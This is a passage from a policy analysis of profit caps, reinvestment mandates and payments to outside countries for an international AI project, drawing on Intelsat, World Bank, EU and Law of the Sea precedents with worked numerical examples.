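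In either year, the project needs only 51 billion dollars of revenue to cover its costs and pay this return. If customers bought the same amount as before, the board would have to cut charges by about 24 percent after the ordinary year and by more than 98 percent after the windfall year. Members would earn 14 billion dollars a year in both cases. The example treaty described earlier also limits members' returns, but it gives the excess to non-members, whereas under Intelsat's rules it would go to users.

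Some of the AI system's users would be in countries outside the project. Article V of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) required Intelsat to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. If an AI project followed the same rule, non-members would share in the windfall without any aid budget or special fund. Their share would depend on how much AI they bought, so a rich non-member would gain far more than a poor one.

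A price cut of 98 percent would also create a shortage. Customers would want much more computing than the project could supply, and the board would have to ration access or spend heavily on new data centres. Anyone who received a ration could resell it at a higher price and keep the windfall.

Intelsat had a mild version of this problem, because its members bought capacity and resold it to telephone companies and broadcasters. In 1991 Intelsat charged 390 dollars a month for a voice circuit that COMSAT resold for 610, a mark-up of 56 percent, according to *Alpha Lyracom Intelsat and Comsat* (1991). The mark-up on a video channel was 40 percent. The mark-up was not all profit, since part of it covered COMSAT's own costs and the US communications regulator supervised its rates. But limiting Intelsat's returns did not guarantee low prices for the companies that bought from its members. An AI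 project that sold access through one national licensee in each country would need to regulate the licensees too.

If revenue did not cover running costs, the board could borrow, use its operating funds or require members to contribute more in proportion to their shares. If the example project failed but still had 15 billion dollars of running costs to pay, A could owe another 7.5 billion, B 4.5 billion and C 3 billion. A ceiling on capital, initially 500 million dollars, gave members some protection. The board could raise it by only 10 percent without a decision of all the signatories. Such a ceiling may matter more to a finance ministry than the rate of return, because members of a struggling AI project could otherwise be required to fund one training run after another.

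### Trading shares at book value

When the shares changed, members had to buy and sell the difference among themselves. Article 7 fixed the price at net book value (the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts), so no one estimated what an outside buyer would pay.

Suppose that after the ordinary year the example project has written off 20 billion of its 100 billion dollars in assets and has no debts, so its book value is 80 billion. In the latest figures, A accounts for 40 percent of use, and B and C for 30 percent each. A must now sell ten percentage points to C, and the basic price is 8 billion dollars.

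Article 7 then corrected for any returns that Intelsat had overpaid or underpaid. If the project had paid out the whole balance of 30 billion before it cut its charges, members would have received 16 billion more than they were due. Deducting this excess lowers the valuation to 64 billion and the price of ten points by 1.6 billion, to 6.4 billion. That 1.6 billion is the excess that A received on the shares it is selling. A seller therefore gives back its overpayment through the lower price, while a member that keeps its share keeps the extra cash, at least until it sells.

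After a windfall year, the same correction lowers the valuation to minus 2,906 billion dollars, because the excess of 2,986 billion is far larger than the book value. Read literally, the formula would make A pay C about 291 billion dollars to take the ten points. Intelsat's negotiators had no reason to plan for returns on this scale. Article 7 contains no special rule for a negative valuation, so an AI treaty that borrowed the formula would need to add one.

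Book value is more dangerous just before a windfall because it excludes future income. If the project has trained a model that will earn 3 trillion dollars a year but has not yet sold access to it, the book value is still about 80 billion, so C can buy ten points for 8 billion. This is a reasonable price if the limit on returns stays in force, because C has bought the right to a 14 percent return on 8 billion and the gradual repayment of its money. But if the members later abolish the limit, the same ten points will bring in 300 billion a year.

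A member that expected the limit to disappear could buy more access than it needed in the six months before 1 March to qualify for a larger share. Members whose use had fallen would have to sell part of their share, although they might regain some of it if other members turned down increases.

Book value would instead be too high if the assets lost value faster than the accounts showed. Suppose better chips appear and the project's assets would sell for only 20 billion dollars. C would still have to pay 8 billion for ten points that were now worth 2 billion. It could ask for a smaller share, but another member would have to take the rest on the same terms. It could also use the system less, but that would reduce the revenue of a project that was already struggling. AI chips and models have less predictable working lives than satellites did, so their book value could be misleading within a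 year.

### What the members received

Intelsat's board set a target for returns well above the cost of safe borrowing. Johnson gives 14 percent for 1988, and COMSAT's report for 1993 gives a pre-tax range of 16 to 18 percent. Over the same period, the average yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 9 percent to about 6 percent. The two target figures may not be exactly comparable, but the allowance for risk appears to have grown while interest rates fell. Members with larger investment shares had more votes on the board. A rule that ties returns to world interest rates may therefore limit them less than it appears to if the investors decide how much to add for risk.

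At 18 percent, members of the example project would be owed 18 billion dollars in the ordinary year, and charges would have to fall by only 12 billion. The difference hardly matters in the windfall year.

Members kept much less than the target rate of 16 to 18 percent, because a large part of each member's return came from its own charges. COMSAT's report describes the target rate as a return on the part of a member's capital that other members or non-owners used. In 1993 COMSAT earned 26 million dollars from its ownership of Intelsat after subtracting the charges it had paid, or about 7 percent of its part of the owners' equity. In March 1994 its ownership share fell from 21.8 to 20.2 percent, and at the year-end book value the other members would have paid it about 27 million dollars for the difference.

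Intelsat's revenue more than doubled between 1987 and 2000, from $519 million to $1.1 billion, and SpaceNews put its net income for 2000 at $504 million. A country with the minimum share of 0.05 percent had a claim on about $250,000 of that profit. Such a country benefited mainly from the telephone and television service, which it could have bought at the same rates without being a member.

There is less evidence that the limit on returns pushed charges down. Intelsat's monthly rate for a standard voice circuit was 390 dollars in both 1988 and 1991, so it fell only after adjusting for inflation. Johnson took some of the financial figures from a March 1988 Intelsat paper, *Excess Compensation*, which suggests that members may have been receiving more than the target at the time. Intelsat's income was never large enough to test what its members would have done with a windfall. Giving up 2,986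 billion dollars for the sake of customers would have been much harder than accepting a limit on the profits from telephone circuits.

### Why the members gave up the treaty system

Competition weakened the link between ownership and use. COMSAT was the formal American user, but the telephone company AT&T and its foreign partners were involved in about 40 percent of Intelsat's full-time circuits, and those circuits produced about 32 percent of its revenue. AT&T could move calls to its own undersea cables without losing any return on an Intelsat share, because COMSAT held the American share. Growth in Intelsat's full-time circuits slowed from about 25 percent a year in 1980 to 7 percent in 1987.

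Intelsat averaged its costs across the world, so customers paid the same rate on the busy Atlantic routes as on routes with very few calls. Cables and rival satellites could undercut it on the busy routes, and the treaty made it difficult to respond. Johnson recommended setting prices route by route, but thought the treaty's ban on price discrimination might prevent this. Johnson also saw that if returns fell below the target, members would want to reduce their investments but could not all do so at once, because each seller needed another member to buy and no outsider could take a share without joining.

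Intelsat's revenue in 2000 was 1.1 billion dollars, well above the 673 million in Johnson's main projection, so running out of money was not why its members converted it into a company. Forethought attributes the change largely to a loss of support among rich countries. Competition in those countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and under the equal-price rule developing countries got the same reduction, though they would otherwise have paid much more. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less interest in winning developing countries' goodwill.

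Other governments and companies also had complaints. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out in *Competition in International Satellite Communications* that many of the national bodies that owned Intelsat also decided which rival satellites could operate in their home markets. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, testified in 1997 that the old structure had become "difficult to sustain" because private companies could now provide the same services. Most member governments in developing countries were more worried about losing basic services, according to the GAO's 1996 study of possible reforms, *Telecommunications*.

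Congress pressed for full privatisation in the ORBIT Act of 2000, which GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) later reviewed. Intelsat's members approved privatisation that November. On 18 July 2001 they transferred almost all of Intelsat's assets and debts to a company in Bermuda, and the former members became the company's shareholders. The limit on returns and the yearly trading at book value ended.

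The law also required the company to sell shares to the public to "substantially dilute" the former members' ownership. The first deadline was October 2001, which the US regulator could extend to the end of 2002 (FCC, 2003). The company was still privately held when four investment groups bought it in January 2005. They paid $18.75 a share in a deal worth about $5 billion, including about $2 billion of debt, according to AIB's *Intelsat announces completion of acquisition by Zeus Holdings Limited*, so the shareholders received about $3 billion. Lockheed Martin, which had taken over COMSAT, was the largest shareholder, with 24 percent according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat's Buyers Eye Cash Flow* (2004). Its share of the price would have been about $720 million.

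The sequence matters for an AI treaty because members can keep a windfall if they can turn the project into a company. Suppose A sells its ten points to C at book value in March for 8 billion dollars. In July the members privatise the project, and investors value it at ten times its ordinary profit, or 300 billion. The ten points are now worth 30 billion, so C has gained 22 billion in four months, and the users have lost their claim to lower charges. A treaty could reduce the temptation to privatise by requiring members that do so to give any value above book value to the users or to some public purpose, and by making this rule harder to amend than the rest.

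Promises to the public can also weaken after a sale. A small treaty body, ITSO, remained after 2001 to see that Intelsat kept its public-service commitments, but it depended on Intelsat for money, and the contract between them left the amount open to negotiation. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that Intelsat refused to apply the agreed formula and chose to pay much less. This is one side's account, but the contract was weak in any case because it gave Intelsat a say in its supervisor's budget. A similar body for AI would be safer if it received a fixed percentage of revenue, paid before most other claims.

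### Eutelsat, Inmarsat and Intersputnik

Eutelsat, Europe's regional satellite organisation, copied Intelsat's approach. Its operating agreement, published in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (1997), also valued a member's interest by multiplying its investment share by a valuation of the assets. Inmarsat, the organisation for communication with ships, had become a company by 1999, and Eutelsat became one in 2001. These conversions suggest that the pressure on Intelsat came from the wider satellite market and had little to do with its particular rules.

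Intersputnik, founded in 1971 under Soviet leadership, is still a treaty organisation, with 26 member states and headquarters in Moscow. It describes its main business as leasing satellite capacity to broadcasters, telecommunications companies and other firms. It pays its members differently from Intelsat, but it has always been far smaller, so it is weak evidence about how states would divide very large sums.

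An undated version of Intersputnik's *Accord d'exploitation*, its operating agreement, provides for a "guaranteed dividend", defined as a percentage of the share capital that a committee of the organisation approves. Intelsat's target rate was meant to limit returns, whereas a guaranteed dividend is meant to provide a minimum. If the example project guaranteed 5 percent, its members would expect 5 billion dollars a year. The project could easily pay this in the ordinary year, but if it failed, it could pay only by returning some of the members' own capital. A guarantee may help to persuade a cautious finance ministry to join, but in the windfall year it would cover only 5 billion dollars, and the other 2,995 billion would need a separate rule.

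The agreement also separates compulsory contributions, which members cannot reclaim, from voluntary ones, which Intersputnik must refund if the member asks. A refundable contribution lets a small member leave without finding a buyer. But refunds would be risky for an AI project because it would have spent the money on chips and electricity. At the first sign of failure, every member would want to ask for its refund before the others did.

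Intersputnik pays dividends in practice. One of its newsletters, also undated, reports that revenue more than doubled over the period and that payments to members rose nearly 3.5 times, but gives no dollar amounts. Dividends grew much faster than revenue, which suggests that members receive more than a fixed minimum when business is good, unless they also put in much more capital.

Each country has one vote on Intersputnik's board regardless of its investment share, and if the members cannot agree unanimously, two-thirds of those voting can decide, according to Intersputnik's *Board*. Under this rule, B and C could set general policy for the three-member example project against the wishes of A, which had supplied half the capital. A would be unlikely to invest 50 billion dollars on those terms unless the treaty itself fixed the dividend rule and required A's consent to change it.

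## Public ventures that keep their earnings

Intelsat paid its members a return on their capital every year. Many other public bodies owned jointly by several states keep everything they earn, some by choice and others because they are required to reinvest it.

A venture that pays no dividends can hold its earnings as reserves, which absorb losses and make borrowing cheaper. It can also spend them on its next project, so that members have to contribute less, or give them to an outside purpose, such as aid to poor countries. Members might one day receive the reserves, and a better AI system might be worth more to them than the cash, but they cannot recover money given away.

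### Two banks that pay no dividends

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, borrows cheaply on financial markets and lends mostly to middle-income countries. Its Articles of Agreement, negotiated by the founding states in 1944, allow dividends, but it has never paid one. Each year the Board of Governors, on which every member state has a seat, decides how much net income to keep and how much, if any, to distribute. Members whose own currency IBRD has lent out would first receive up to 2 percent on the amount of those loans, and all members would then divide the rest in proportion to their shares. The first step would have favoured the United States, because most early loans were in dollars.

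IBRD's members have other reasons to be satisfied. Borrowing countries want cheap loans more than a small dividend. Rich countries have promised far more capital than they have paid in, and IBRD could demand the rest if it were unable to repay its own lenders. Retained profit makes that less likely. By mid-2023, IBRD had kept more than $30 billion in profits, compared with the roughly $20 billion its members had paid in.

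The EU treaties require the European Investment Bank (EIB), which belongs to the EU member states, to operate on a non-profit basis. Its statute requires it to set interest rates that cover its costs and risks and build up a reserve fund of up to 10 percent of its subscribed capital. That fund is full, at about 25 billion euros, but the statute also lets the directors create additional reserves, so the bank still keeps its profits. Its surplus for 2023 was about 2.3 billion euros. If an AI project's reserves were limited with a similar exception, the project would not have to pay anything out.

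A member that leaves the EIB can lose its claim to these profits. When the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, the withdrawal agreement returned the 3.5 billion euros of capital the country had paid in, in twelve yearly instalments, but gave it no interest and no share of the reserves. The UK held about 16 percent of the shares, so it would have received more than 7 billion euros if the reserves had been divided by shareholding. The bank replaced the British capital by converting some of its reserves into capital, so the remaining states did not have to pay in new money to replace it.

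IBRD's Articles give a departing member more. The bank must buy back the member's shares at book value, which includes retained profit, although it can withhold payment while the country still has loans outstanding. Suppose the example project keeps all its earnings on top of its original 100 billion dollars of capital, and one member then leaves.

| Payment to a departing member, billions of dollars | A | B | C |
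|---|---|---|---|
| Capital only, as for the United Kingdom | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Book value after five ordinary years | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| Book value after one windfall year | 1,550 | 930 | 620 |

If members can leave at book value, the mandate binds them only while they stay. After a windfall year, A could give notice and collect the 1,500 billion dollars withheld under the mandate. Repaying departing members only their capital removes that incentive, but it may also discourage a cautious state from joining, since leaving would mean giving up its share of everything the project had saved.

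### Profits for the poorest countries

IBRD gives some of its profit to the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank fund that provides grants and very cheap loans to the poorest countries. The Articles do not mention IDA, which the member states created 16 years later. IBRD's governors approved the first transfer, of 50 million dollars, in 1964, and transfers had totaled roughly 15 billion dollars by the early 2020s.

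The governors decide the amount each year, and it has varied widely. From its income for the year to June 2015, IBRD transferred 650 million of the 686 million dollars it had available to IDA. It later adopted a formula that kept more for its own lending. For the year to June 2023, it had about 1.3 billion dollars to allocate, of which about 920 million went into reserves and about 290 million to IDA. The remaining 100 million went into a surplus account, which the governors can use for other grants.

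IDA therefore received about 22 percent. The same share of the example project's profit would be 6.6 billion dollars in the ordinary year and 660 billion in the windfall year. Donor governments pledged IDA 23.7 billion dollars for the three years from July 2025, or about 8 billion a year. Adding 6.6 billion would nearly double that annual amount, while 660 billion would be more than 80 times as much, and IDA could not spend it without becoming a completely different institution.

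Borrowers have reason to object to these transfers, because IBRD's profit comes partly from the interest they pay. Kapur (2002) argued in *The Common Pool Dilemma of Global Public Goods* that rich shareholders used the bank's income to support good causes while its borrowers bore much of the cost. An AI project could repeat this problem if it raised its prices to pay for a development fund, because the customers paying those prices would include hospitals and small firms in poor countries.

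### EU partnerships that may not distribute profit

The rule is stricter for the EU's Joint Undertakings, partnerships in which the EU, companies and sometimes national governments fund research in fields such as aviation and computer chips. The regulation that set up nine of them in 2021 forbids them from paying any surplus to their members, except when a partnership closes. Until then, they must use all their resources for their own objectives.

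EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers, most closely resembles an AI project because it has computing time to sell. Its 2021 regulation allowed it to offer up to a fifth of the EU's computing time to commercial users and use the income for its operating costs.

The ban on distributions costs the members little, because a Joint Undertaking rarely owns the most valuable results. Under the EU's research rules, a company or university owns what it discovers with a grant. A company can therefore earn a great deal from the research while the partnership that paid for it reports no profit. The same could happen in an AI project that banned dividends but let one member's national laboratory own the model weights.

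The exception for closure would be just as important. When a Joint Undertaking closes, its current members pay its debts from its assets and divide the rest in proportion to their financial contributions. Under this rule, if the example project had saved 3 trillion dollars, A, B and C could dissolve it and divide the money among themselves. A charity that closes must usually pass its remaining assets to another charity, and an AI treaty could apply the same principle by requiring any surplus to be spent on the purpose stated in the mandate.

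### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). They want it to do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing for a university, according to the official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Its planned subjects include models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientific research. Such a laboratory may have nothing to sell for years, so its founders give up little at first by making it non-profit. They also have a motive other than income, since Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the project as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers.

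EFAI will have two parts, a consortium of states and a laboratory. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that the EU created to make multi-country projects quicker and simpler to set up, as OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) explains. The consortium will pool computing time from national and European machines, and more states will be able to join. It will also be a shareholder in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, Libnanews reported. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and write the rules for allocating public resources. At the launch, the founders had not yet set up the consortium or the company, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium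 AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

A European company can normally pay dividends, so the laboratory's statutes would need to prohibit them. If the consortium were the only shareholder, the states might be able to remove that prohibition later by voting within the consortium. The firmness of the non-profit commitment will therefore depend on the wording of both the laboratory's and the consortium's statutes.

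The founders value the resources for the first phase at more than 1 billion euros. Private partners have committed 800 million euros of this over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The partners will contribute money, computing time and engineering help, but the founders have not published how much of this is cash or how much each company will give.

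The states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. Libnanews describes this offer as still under study, with no decision announced on which countries or sites would supply the hours. At 2 euros an hour, the time would be worth 1 billion euros over the five years, more than the private commitment. The actual value depends on the machines, because an hour on an old processor is worth much less than an hour on a new one. In a project that paid dividends, the states would have to agree on these values to calculate each party's investment share, but in a non-profit laboratory they don't need to.

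The founders will still have to decide who can profit from the discoveries. They promise open science but also want the research to produce start-ups, and they have not specified how they will reconcile the two. The announcement sets no licences for the laboratory's results, models or weights. Open licences would let any company use them, including the foreign competitors Europe wants to rely on less. An exclusive licence would give one start-up an advantage and could bring in a fee, but other European firms and universities would lose access.

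The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has published its own plan for a "CERN for AI", argues in its comments on a proposed European Frontier AI Initiative that researchers at a non-profit can try riskier ideas because they don't face commercial pressure to release products quickly. The think tank also supports handing over the companies that emerge once private investors can fund them. This is sensible if the aim is to build an industry, but taxpayers would pay for the riskiest years and private investors could receive most of the gains.

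The laboratory could keep part of those gains by taking a stake in each company at the start. If it held 10 percent of a start-up that later sold for 5 billion euros, it would receive 500 million, well over half of what the private partners have promised for five years. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the European Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies. The fund could buy shares in EFAI's start-ups, but it would probably have to pay the market price for what the laboratory could have reserved in advance.

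The founding companies can also benefit without dividends. AMD, for example, would gain if the researchers wrote software that made its chips more attractive to other customers.

### Giving up 30 billion dollars or 3 trillion

Members can accept a full mandate fairly easily in the example project's ordinary year, because they would probably have to return any dividends anyway. If the project needs 30 billion dollars for its next generation of chips, it can pay A a dividend of 15 billion and then ask A for 15 billion of new capital. Keeping the money has the same result, and three finance ministries don't have to ask their legislatures for more.

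The two methods are no longer equivalent if the project has fewer good uses for the money. If only 10 billion dollars of new investment were worthwhile, the mandate would still keep the other 20 billion in the project, when half of it would otherwise go to A. The members must also want what the project produces. In the earlier bargaining example, A could earn 15 billion a year alone, so it would join a project that paid no cash only if better AI, cheaper access and its claim on the reserves were worth at least that much to it. If C hardly used the system and had invested for the return, it would have no reason to join.

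In the windfall year, the project would struggle to spend its profit. That profit would cover three training runs of the trillion-dollar size Forethought projects. If the project saved the money instead, its reserves after one year would be larger than any sovereign wealth fund. C would be giving up $600 billion a year, thirty times its original investment, and its government would have to explain why it was still taxing people to fund schools and pensions.

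The mandate's survival would then depend on the voting rule. IBRD's governors can approve a dividend by a simple majority of votes. Under the same rule, if votes in the example project followed investment shares, A could end the mandate with the support of either B or C. Amending IBRD's Articles requires 85 percent of the votes. That threshold would give even C a veto, but C would want its 600 billion as much as the others wanted theirs. A veto protects the mandate only if it belongs to someone who benefits from the mandate, such as a representative of the non-members or the organisation that receives the money.

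IBRD and the EIB earn yearly profits of around 2 or 3 percent of their own funds, whereas the example project would earn thirty times its capital in a year. Their records are good evidence that states will forgo an ordinary profit for decades, but very weak evidence that they would forgo a windfall. A more realistic treaty might require the project to reinvest the first 50 billion dollars of profit each year and apply a different rule to the rest.

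### Faster development and weaker oversight

Reinvestment could make AI development faster than the members or the public want. If the example project reinvested everything and continued to earn 30 percent on each new dollar, its capital would grow from 100 billion to about 370 billion dollars in five years. If it reinvested half, its capital would grow to about 200 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because returns would likely fall as the project grew, but the reinvestment rule could still greatly affect the project's size. Rival developers might respond by spending more themselves.

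Paying dividends would not necessarily slow AI development. A could spend its 15 billion dollars a year on a national AI programme, which would compete with the joint one and might be less careful. The mandate speeds up development overall only if the members would have spent most of their dividends on something else. That seems likely for a government that needs the money for hospitals, and less likely for one that sees AI as essential to its defence.

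The treaty could also name safety research or some other public good as the purpose of the mandate. The example treaty reinvests 20 percent of profit, or 6 billion dollars in the ordinary year. If a safety researcher cost 1 million dollars a year including computing, that would pay for 6,000 of them. But a project that already spent 3 billion of its running costs on safety could move those researchers onto the new budget and use the savings to train larger models, so safety spending would rise by only 3 billion. To prevent this, the treaty would have to set a minimum for ordinary safety spending and require the new money to be spent in addition to it.

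It would also need a narrow definition of safety, because some safety research can speed up AI development. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and the method later made chatbots much more useful and popular. Independent testing and protection against theft are less likely to speed up development.

In the windfall year, 20 percent would be 600 billion dollars, enough to pay 600,000 researchers. Nobody could find that many qualified people quickly. Vaccines, clean energy or direct payments to poor households could use much more money, so a mandate with a public purpose should allow spending to shift from safety research to these uses as profits rise.

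Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers who retain more cash than they have good projects for tend to spend it on bad ones, because a larger company gives them more power. His main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration after the returns no longer justified it. Paying the cash out forces managers to defend their plans to investors whenever they need more.

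IBRD's history supports this argument. Although it keeps its profits, it has sometimes needed new capital, and its members have demanded changes in return. In 2018 they agreed to pay in another 7.5 billion dollars as part of a package that also raised loan charges for richer borrowers and limited the growth of staff salaries. An AI project with a windfall would never need to ask its members for money, so they would lose this influence just as the managers became most powerful.

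Giving a venture's profits to an outside purpose limits its managers' influence only if someone else controls the money. IDA has the same president and staff as IBRD, so transfers from IBRD to IDA reduce IBRD's reserves but not the responsibilities of the World Bank's management. An AI project's managers would similarly keep their influence if they ran the safety institute or development fund that received its profits.

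The members could limit the managers' freedom by reserving the right to approve each large training run, even when the project could pay for it from past earnings. They could also cap the reserves. With a cap of 100 billion dollars, the example project would reach the limit after a little over three ordinary years, or after twelve days of a windfall, and would have to send any excess to a separate organisation. An expiry date would be a further check, since the managers would have to justify the mandate again after, say, ten years. But it would also give A, B and C a chance to end the mandate and take the money themselves, so the treaty would need to specify where the accumulated earnings would go if the members failed to agree on a renewal.

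## Treaties that owe payments to outside countries

IBRD's governors vote each year on how much of the bank's profit to give to the poorest countries. A treaty could instead make such payments mandatory and fix the percentage before anyone knew how large the profits would be. Governments have written four sets of rules that come close to this. Two are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, one for oil far from the coast and one for minerals on the deep seabed. The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, covers genetic material from the open ocean. The Cali Fund, created in 2024 under the UN's biodiversity convention, covers genetic data in online databases. By November 2026, companies had paid $10,588 into the Cali Fund, and the other three schemes appear to have collected nothing.

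| Rules | Who pays | Base and rate | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore production beyond 200 nautical miles | Coastal states | 1 to 7 percent of the value or volume produced | States in the Convention, with priority for poor and landlocked ones |
| Deep-seabed mining | Mining companies | A royalty, with rates still undecided | Humanity as a whole, by a formula still undecided |
| High Seas Treaty | Developed countries in the treaty | Half of each country's dues to the treaty's budget | Developing countries in the treaty |
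| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic data, if they choose to | 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue | Mainly developing countries, with at least half for indigenous peoples and local communities |

### Offshore oil beyond 200 nautical miles

A coastal state controls the oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and further out wherever its continental shelf extends beyond that. When governments negotiated the Convention, landlocked states and states with narrow shelves wanted every claim to stop at 200 miles. They accepted claims beyond that line in return for a share of what other states produced there. The states with wide shelves were therefore paying for recognition of a valuable claim, which the others could have withheld. Countries outside a joint AI project would have less to offer in return for payments, though a promise not to train rival models, as in Forethought's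 proposal, would have some value to the members.

Under Article 82 of the Convention, a coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 percent of the value or volume of that year's output. The rate then rises by one point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth year, where it remains. The state can pay in money or with a share of the output. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

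The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the Convention's parties. It must divide them among those parties, so a country that has not joined the Convention receives nothing. An AI treaty could copy this structure, with a small group of states that invests in the project and a larger group that follows the treaty's rules and receives payments.

No state appears to have paid yet. Canada may be the first to do so, because the Bay du Nord oil discovery lies about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland. Even if production there began in the early 2030s, the first payment would be due only in the sixth year of production.

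If the example project followed Article 82 and took in 75 billion dollars every year, it would pay nothing for five years, 750 million in the sixth and 5.25 billion in the twelfth. Over the twelve years, outside countries would receive 21 billion dollars, or 2.3 percent of total revenue. If a windfall began in the third year, they would receive nothing from its first three years.

The free years suit an oil field, which takes a long time to pay back its investment and can produce for decades. An AI model might be obsolete before the charge begins in its sixth year. If an AI treaty treated each new model or data centre as a new site, the project might never have to pay, so the treaty would have to count the years from the project's first sale.

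### Royalties from the deep seabed

The Convention declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's shelf, to be the "common heritage of mankind". No state can own them. A company needs a sponsoring state and a contract from the Seabed Authority, and will owe the Authority royalties once it starts commercial mining. The Authority must first cover its own running costs. It can share the rest among countries, put it into its own mining company, the Enterprise, or compensate developing countries whose mines on land lose business.

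Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, noted that the Authority had not approved a single commercial contract. The Authority's Council left the mining rules unfinished again in March 2026, and benefit-sharing was among the open questions, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* explains that the sharing rules also need the approval of the Assembly, in which every party sits, and that the Authority cannot apply them provisionally. About 40 countries support a moratorium on mining, so some governments may be in no hurry to settle the rules.

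The Council still has to decide how much miners will pay. At the March meeting it discussed the royalty system, allowances for environmental damage and an "equalization measure", which would stop companies with low taxes at home from gaining an advantage. It also considered taking a share of the profit when a company sells its mining rights, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). A royalty on production does not capture that profit. In the earlier Intelsat example, C bought ten points of the AI project for 8 billion dollars, and their value rose to 30 billion. If C sold them, the project's revenue would not change, so a charge on revenue would collect nothing from the sale.

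*The benefit sharing regime of the International Seabed Authority* (2025), a study from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), treats miners' payments as compensation to humanity for its losses. On that view, a charge per tonne makes more sense than a share of profit, because humanity loses the same ore whether or not the miner makes money.

The Authority has not decided how to divide the royalties either. In July 2026 its Finance Committee discussed a consultant's plan for a Common Heritage Fund, which would also handle the Article 82 payments. The committee discussed whether the fund should distribute money directly or indirectly, and whether to attach conditions to its use (International Seabed Authority, *Report of the Finance Committee*, 2026). The Council then asked the committee to continue its work (International Seabed Authority, Council decision, 2026).

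Studies for the Authority have proposed formulas that combine a country's population with its income per person. The choice of formula greatly affects each country's share. For example, two countries might divide 110 million dollars, one with 100 million people and an average income of 2,000 dollars, and the other with 10 million people and an average income of 20,000 dollars.

| Rule for dividing 110 million dollars | Larger, poorer country | Smaller, richer country |
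|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per country | 55 million | 55 million |
| Equal amount per person | 100 million | 10 million |
| Amount per person inversely proportional to income | 108.9 million | 1.1 million |

A very small country would receive little under either of the per-person rules, however poor it was. In the example treaty, non-members receive 3 billion dollars in the ordinary year. If they have 6 billion people between them, that is 50 cents each, and an island state with 10,000 inhabitants would receive 5,000 dollars. Such states would probably insist on a minimum payment per country.

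Seabed royalties may never be large enough to justify much argument. An analysis commissioned by Greenpeace assumed that six mines would open in the early 2030s and found that each state's receipts would be tiny relative to its national accounts. Greenpeace has an interest in that conclusion, but the Authority's own budget supports it. The Finance Committee recommended spending 30.7 million dollars over 2027 and 2028, so about the first 15 million dollars of royalties each year would only replace the dues that countries now pay. In June 2026, 49 states were at least two years behind on those dues, and six had never paid anything.

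### Why the United States stayed out

The 1982 seabed rules required much more than money from mining companies and their governments. Companies had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on commercial terms. Governments had to lend the Enterprise money, or guarantee its loans, for its first mine. The Authority could limit production to protect mines on land. Three-quarters of the parties could eventually change the system for all parties, including those that had voted against the change.

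The payment terms in Annex III of the Convention were also heavy. A company could pay 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent after that. Or it could pay 2 percent, later 4 percent, plus 35 to 70 percent of its net proceeds from mining, with the share rising as its return rose. At the early rates, the example project would have paid 3.75 billion dollars in its ordinary year under the first option and roughly 14 billion under the second, so only a project that expected poor results would have chosen the second.

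President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His administration objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, the amendment rule and the United States' lack of influence in the Council of the International Seabed Authority. It also had an alternative to the treaty, since a law Congress passed in 1980 let American companies apply to mine the deep seabed without the Authority.

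Other industrial countries also stayed out, and in 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules. It removed the duty to sell technology, the production limits, the governments' duty to fund the Enterprise's first mine and the special amendment rule. It guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Council and let groups of countries with a common interest, such as the main consumers of metals, block decisions there. It also replaced the 1982 payment terms with the principles that the payment system should be simple and its rates similar to those for mining on land. Under the agreement, the system could consist of a royalty alone or a royalty combined with a share of profit.

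The 1994 agreement kept the duty to share but made sharing easier to delay. The Authority must base financial decisions on the recommendations of its Finance Committee, which has 15 members. The committee settles questions of substance by consensus, so any one member can delay a sharing formula. The five countries that contribute most to the budget have guaranteed seats until the Authority can cover its expenses from its own income.

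The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention. In January 2026 American regulators simplified the permit procedure under the 1980 law. A Canadian company's US subsidiary then applied to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico, according to *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A company that mined under an American permit would owe the Authority no royalty.

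The terms of an AI treaty most like those Reagan rejected would be a compulsory transfer of model weights and a power for outside countries to limit training. The leading AI state would be more likely to sign a treaty that asked it only for money. But the United States did not join the Convention even after the other countries removed most of the terms it objected to, so later concessions may not bring back a leading state that has learned to manage without the treaty.

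### A duty based on dues

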